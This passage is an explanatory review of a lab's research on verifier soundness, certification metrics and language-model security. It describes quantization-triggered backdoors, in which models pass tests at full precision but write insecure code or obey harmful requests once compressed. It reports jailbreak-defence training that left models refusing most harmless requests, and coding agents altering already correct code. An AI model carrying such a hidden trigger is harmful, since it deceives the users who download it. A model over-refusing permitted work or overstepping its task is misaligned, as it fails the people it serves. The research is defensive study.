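All the criticisms above assume that the certificates are true. Some are false, however, because the theorems behind a verifier usually assume exact real numbers, but the verifier runs on a computer, which rounds them.

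In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for adversarial examples that verifiers miss because of rounding. They found an adversarial example for each image, measured its distance from the original and tested whether a verifier would certify the image as robust up to exactly that distance. A sound verifier should never do so. β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a toy network with one hidden neuron. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%) on an ordinary small network.

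These rates probably overstate the problem, because rounding also affects the measured distance. Jin and colleagues also ran a stricter test on linear classifiers, counting an attack only if its true distance was certainly within the certified radius. The highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16% for classifiers trained on MNIST, and from around 50% to around 5% for classifiers with random weights. They did not run the stricter test on neural networks.

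Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up is a better fix than subtracting a small safety margin from every radius. A small margin is unreliable because the researchers could construct a linear classifier whose certificate was wrong by more than 0.1. In their tests on random linear classifiers, rounding the bounds this way reduced the attack's success rate to zero. They did not test the lab's verifiers. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to stay sound under floating-point rounding, and PyRAT's developers say the same of their tool.

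Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than rounding. If one tool proves a property that no other tool can settle, the result may be a real advance or may come from a bug. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proving every instance of the competition's vision transformer benchmark, but these proofs turned out to be unsound. ACT's doubtful 2026 results were on the same benchmark.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed a way to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs that standard attacks fail to find, creating 206 hidden counterexamples. Any tool that "proves" robustness despite one of these counterexamples has a bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs on two networks with a certain kind of pooling layer. Both relied on the same faulty library, so their agreement would have been poor evidence that a result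 was right. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely "proved" 90 to 100% of the vision transformer instances.

PyRAT gave no false proofs, and no tool gave any on the plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The study did not include the lab's tools. Huan Zhang of the α,β-CROWN team co-wrote the study.

Rounding also affected counterexamples, which should be easier to trust because anyone can run the network on the input and check the output. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed an error of 10⁻⁶. Allowing the error made more counterexamples valid, so more of the proofs that contradicted them counted as wrong answers. SobolBox's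 wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 and CORA's from 2 to 20. Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that only fifth and sixth place in the ranking changed.

Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise that the organisers adopted for 2026. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it earns points, but tools that proved the property lose none. Under these rules, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and NeuralSAT had 94. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier's own code.

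### A misleading average

Vechev's group has itself criticised how researchers measure progress on certificates. Papers on randomized smoothing often report the average certified radius over a test set, counting misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a useless classifier can get an arbitrarily high score, given enough samples.

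On a test set with two equally common classes, a classifier that always answers with the first is right on half the images. Noise never changes its answer, so each of those images gets the largest radius that sampling allows, about 3.8σ with the usual 100,000 samples. The average over all images is 1.9σ. A far better classifier, which gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, averages at most 1.28σ.

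This happens because the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues exploited this by training classifiers that ignored hard images and achieved the best average so far on CIFAR-10.

Sun and colleagues also surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024. Ten of these customised their models and claimed the best results to date, and seven of the ten, including the lab's 2022 ensemble paper, based the claim on this average alone. Sun's team recommends reporting how p is distributed over the test images instead of the average. Their criticism doesn't apply to certified accuracy at a fixed ε, the usual measure for deterministic proofs.

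### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers hope to use formal verification for much more than image classifiers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a powerful AI system should come with a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can also be a bound on the probability of harm.

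In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from the same year, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols and can be no better a guide to the world than the model it uses. Dickson argues that, for the most serious threats, the world is too complex to model well enough and nobody can measure its starting conditions accurately. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that relying on verification alone would not make AI safe. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable and don't have to verify whatever systems already exist.

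Dickson's objection hardly affects local robustness proofs. A neural network is a mathematical object and the perturbation set is a formula, so the proof needs no model of physics or biology. But the objection applies once a network controls something physical, such as the quadrotor drone in the competition.

Specifications are hard to write for both kinds of proof. For images, researchers want to cover every change that leaves the content the same to a human eye. Nobody can define that set exactly, so they use a box of width ε, which is a reasonable approximation for small changes. No comparable approximation exists for "this system will not help anyone cause serious harm".

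The lab's field offers some support for Omohundro's reply. Certified training succeeds in making networks verifiable, but it greatly reduces their ordinary accuracy. The guaranteed safe AI proposal might avoid this loss, because the proof need not be about the network. A large model could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a verifier would check only those. By November 2026, AI systems were writing very large computer-checkable proofs, which makes proofs easier to produce, but people still have to specify what "safe" means.

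## The lab's experiments on the security of language models

Since 2024 the lab has published far more about language models than about certification. Its security research on these models consists mostly of attacks and tests, with few proofs.

The change shows in *Martin T. Vechev*, a page in the online computer science bibliography dblp that lists the lab head's papers by year. The table counts journal and conference papers but not preprints or software. A paper counts as certification if it is mainly about proving neural networks robust or training them so that such proofs succeed. Many papers belong in neither column because the group also works on quantum computing, fairness and privacy.

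| Year | All papers | Certification | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2022 | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| 2023 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | 23 | 2 | 14 |
| 2025 | 17 | 3 | 12 |

The sorting is based mostly on titles, so another reader might classify a paper or two differently. The last row is incomplete because in March 2026 the list did not yet include papers from NeurIPS 2025. The three certification papers from 2025 cover CTBench, the average certified radius and smoothing the training loss, and none of them presents a new verifier.

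The SRI Lab's course on trustworthy AI changed more slowly. In 2022 it had parts on robustness, privacy and fairness, but none on language models. The 2023 and 2024 courses each ended with one lecture on language models, and the 2025 course had four, on attacks, privacy, watermarks and evaluation. The course kept its four lectures on certification throughout but dropped its two on fairness.

As of 2026, the SRI Lab describes its focus as "reliable, secure, and trustworthy machine learning, with emphasis on large language models". Its list of topics still includes certification, near the end. Some researchers worked on both certification and language models. Robin Staab, for instance, was on the team that entered the verifier MN-BaB in the 2022 competition, and a year later led the lab's first study of what language models can infer about people.

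### Inferring personal details from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who collects what somebody has written online and asks a language model to guess the writer's age, location or income. In one example, GPT-4 inferred from a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

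For the main experiment, the researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight personal attributes by hand, which took about 112 hours. The labellers could search the internet and see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the comments. GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). These figures measure agreement with the labellers, who had also worked from the posts and could have been wrong about the writers.

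Deleting obvious clues from the posts helped only partly. After a commercial tool removed places, names, dates and ages, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% where the posts had stated an attribute almost openly, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% in the hardest cases. The percentages for the hardest cases are consistent with 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13, so they are weak evidence. The team also simulated a chatbot that steers a conversation to draw out personal details. It guessed correctly 59.2% of the time, but GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users.

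These results are all for 2023 models. Accuracy rose with size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest, so current models are probably better at this. The lab later used the same ability for defence in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (ICLR 2025).

A robustness certificate would not help against an attacker who uses an unmodified model to infer personal details from ordinary text, because the harm comes from the model's correct answers. Proving a text safe would first require a mathematical definition of what it means for a text to reveal nothing about its author.

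### Models that turn harmful when compressed

People who run a language model on their own computer usually compress it first by storing its weights with fewer bits. This step, called quantization, normally changes the model's behaviour slightly. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can make quantization change the model's behaviour a lot.

In one attack the lab studied, the attacker publishes a model on a sharing site such as Hugging Face. The model passes tests at full precision and may look safer than other models, but it misbehaves once users download and compress it. The attacker does not control the compression software, and the prompt needs no secret phrase because compression triggers the harmful behaviour.

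The attack is possible because rounding discards information. Both 0.31 and 0.34 round to 0.3, so many different full-precision models compress to the same small one, and some of them may behave well. For the simpler compression methods, the researchers could calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing the rounded result. As in the lab's verification work, interval arithmetic provided a guarantee, in this case assuring the attacker that the compressed model would stay malicious.

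In one test of StarCoder-3b, a small programming model, the attacked version wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% after compression. The original model had scored 70.5%. The test prompts targeted four kinds of vulnerability in Python, so the 2.8% figure does not apply to code in general. Other compressed models refused up to 39.1% of harmless requests or mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7% of their answers.

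The 2024 study did not cover the more elaborate formats that most people use. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked nine of these formats, from the GGUF family. They could only estimate the limits for the weights, but the estimates were good enough. When they targeted one format at a time, Llama 3.1 8B wrote secure code at least 99.7% of the time at full precision and at most 20.0% of the time after compression. They also attacked a safety-trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The harmful requests in their test succeeded 8.0% of the time before compression and 93.7% afterwards.

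Neither study tested a model with more than about 8 billion parameters. In 2025 the lab published preprints on related attacks, including one triggered by pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can undo the attack. In one compressed model, Phi-2, this raised the share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% with almost no loss on standard benchmarks. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to program. The right amount differs between models, and the researchers found it by trial and error. They also recommend testing the compressed model itself. Certificates call for the same caution, because a proof about a network may not hold after its weights are rounded.

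### Testing whether generated code is secure

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write a web application's backend, or server-side code, that both works and withstands attack. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. Functional tests check whether each program does its job, and then exploits written by security experts test whether it can be attacked.

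One task is to write a calculator that receives sums as text. The shortest solution runs the text as code. This gives correct answers, but a user can send a harmful program instead of a sum.

In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs in about 60% of the tasks, more than any of the other ten models. Its o3-mini most often wrote programs that worked and withstood every exploit, at 35%. Overall, the exploits broke around half of the working programs. In a follow-up test, a general reminder to follow good security practice clearly helped the three reasoning models but made little difference to the others.

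A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands all the experts' exploits may still have a weakness they did not think of. The 35% figure is therefore an upper bound on how often o3-mini wrote correct and secure code. Attacks and benchmarks in general can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain.

Vero and colleagues considered static analysis, which examines code without running it, but decided against it because existing tools raise false alarms, miss whole classes of fault and support only some frameworks. Citing the Cousots' paper on abstract interpretation, they acknowledge that static analysis can cover every path through a program, while tests may miss some. They think this matters less here because their exploits target concrete weaknesses that follow from what the application is supposed to do. That is a good reason to trust the failures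 they found, but it doesn't make the list of exploits complete.

*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to BaxBench, used GPT-5 to write new tests and exploits. The system accepts an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable program and fails against a repaired version. On the original BaxBench tasks, these exploits lowered the upper bound on security, which showed that the experts who wrote the original exploits had missed some weaknesses.

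The system also produced 40 new applications at three levels of difficulty. Each cost less than $4 and took a person about 15 minutes to check, compared with three hours to write one by hand. The hardest set was difficult even for the best models tested, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Those models date from 2025, and the original BaxBench scores are older, so neither set of results covers the best models of late 2026.

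The lab has since moved on to agents that edit existing code. In March 2026 it reported that when code was already correct, coding agents still tried to "fix" it more than half the time.

### Training models to resist jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. Attackers may rephrase the request or append text that a program has optimised for the purpose. Adversarial training, a standard defence, generates such attacks and trains the model to refuse them.

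Generating real prompts is slow, so some methods perturb the vectors that represent the words inside the model. These perturbations stay within a ball of radius ε around the original request, much like the perturbation sets in the lab's proofs, and a paraphrase can lie far outside that ball. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) therefore rephrases the request first and then perturbs the vectors of the rephrased version. This covers more of what attackers do, but it yields no certificate.

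The researchers tested the result with 40 harmful requests, each made directly and through six kinds of attack. They counted a request as successful if any of its seven attempts worked.

| Model | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after | Harmless requests answered, before | Harmless requests answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 15% | 98.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 25% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
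| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 15% | 99.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 47.2% |

The improvement in robustness is large, and training the biggest model cost only about $53. But three of the four models then refused most of the harmless requests in a test for excessive caution. The comparison with earlier defences is also less one-sided than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports that attacks succeed more than 50% of the time against earlier defences, but the rate was 40% for a Llama 3 model that another group had released. That model also answered more of the harmless requests (63.6%) than the MixAT version did.

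The 7.5% for the largest model represents three successes in 40 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. This estimate accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of requests, not for attacks that nobody ran.

### Where the lab still proves things

The lab still offers guarantees for some of what language models produce. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines a language model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. A program can therefore rule out tokens that would break a formal rule before each choice is made. The paper builds on *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), which did this with types, the labels such as "number" and "string" that let a compiler reject operations that make no sense.

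The method allows a token only if some continuation leads to a program with correct types. Suppose a function must return a number, and the model has written `return "twenty"`. The method forbids a semicolon, because the function would then return a string, but it allows `.length`, because the length of a string is a number. If the implementation is sound and the model finishes the program, the types will be correct whatever the prompt was.

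The guarantee covers types, but not whether the program does what it should. If the function should multiply a price by a quantity, the method also accepts code that adds them, since both results are numbers. Ordinary types don't rule out most security faults either. For example, a database command is a string even if a user can insert their own instructions into it.

Mündler and colleagues developed the method for a small theoretical language and then extended it to TypeScript, which is widely used. The method more than halved compilation errors across a range of models and made their programs correct more often. Unsurprisingly, some errors remained, because a program that the model leaves unfinished may not compile.

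This approach avoids the problem of scale because it checks only the text and never analyses the network. A model with a trillion parameters is therefore no harder to constrain than a small one. But the guarantee is modest, because it covers only properties that a program can check in the text.

The lab also continues to research certificates for image classifiers. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev address a drawback of using the same amount of noise σ for every image. With the 10,000 noisy copies of each image they use, no certified radius can exceed about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 3.2 for σ = 1. More noise raises this limit but hides detail and makes the classifier less accurate.

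Their method uses a second network to choose σ for each image. If an attacker could change that choice by altering the image slightly, the usual proof would fail, so they smooth the second network as well and certify that its choice stays the same for nearby images. The method does well at both small and large radii, which no single σ can achieve, and takes modestly more computation. On CIFAR-10, the classifier has 87 million parameters and the denoising network it works with has 50 million.

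### Why the agenda changed

The lab may have conceded that certification does not scale. The gap between the networks that verifiers can handle and the models people use supports this reading, and so does the lab's record. After DeepT certified small text classifiers in 2021, the lab's best-known work on language models consisted of attacks and benchmarks.

Scale alone can't explain the lab's choice of problems, however. A verifier a thousand times faster still couldn't determine whether a text reveals its author's income, because nobody has defined the property to verify. The compression attack exploits the difference between two versions of a model, and BaxBench tests programs, which are far smaller than the models that wrote them. If these papers show a limit of formal verification, it is the difficulty of writing specifications, which unlimited computing power would not remove.

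The other reading is that the lab changed its research because the risks had changed. This fits the timing better, since the limits of verification were already clear in 2021, but the lab shifted in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had brought language models to the public. Demand from companies and regulators changed too. SRI Lab news items report that its spin-off LatticeFlow raised $2.8 million to help companies build trustworthy AI, and that a later spin-off, Invariant Labs, worked on securing AI agents until another company acquired it. In 2024 the group co-wrote COMPL-AI, which turns requirements of the EU's AI Act into tests for language models.

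The privacy study and both compression studies drew on a Swiss grant named "Certified Safe, Fair and Robust Artificial Intelligence". For those papers, at least, the lab kept the same funder when it changed its subject, so a new funder does not explain the change.

The lab's recent work is also closer to its earlier work than the table suggests. Vechev co-wrote a paper on completing code with statistical language models in 2014, four years before AI2. In 2018, the lab published both AI2 and a tool that searches for violations of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data. It was already looking for failures while developing its proofs, so the recent papers probably reflect a change in what the lab studies more than a loss of confidence in certification.
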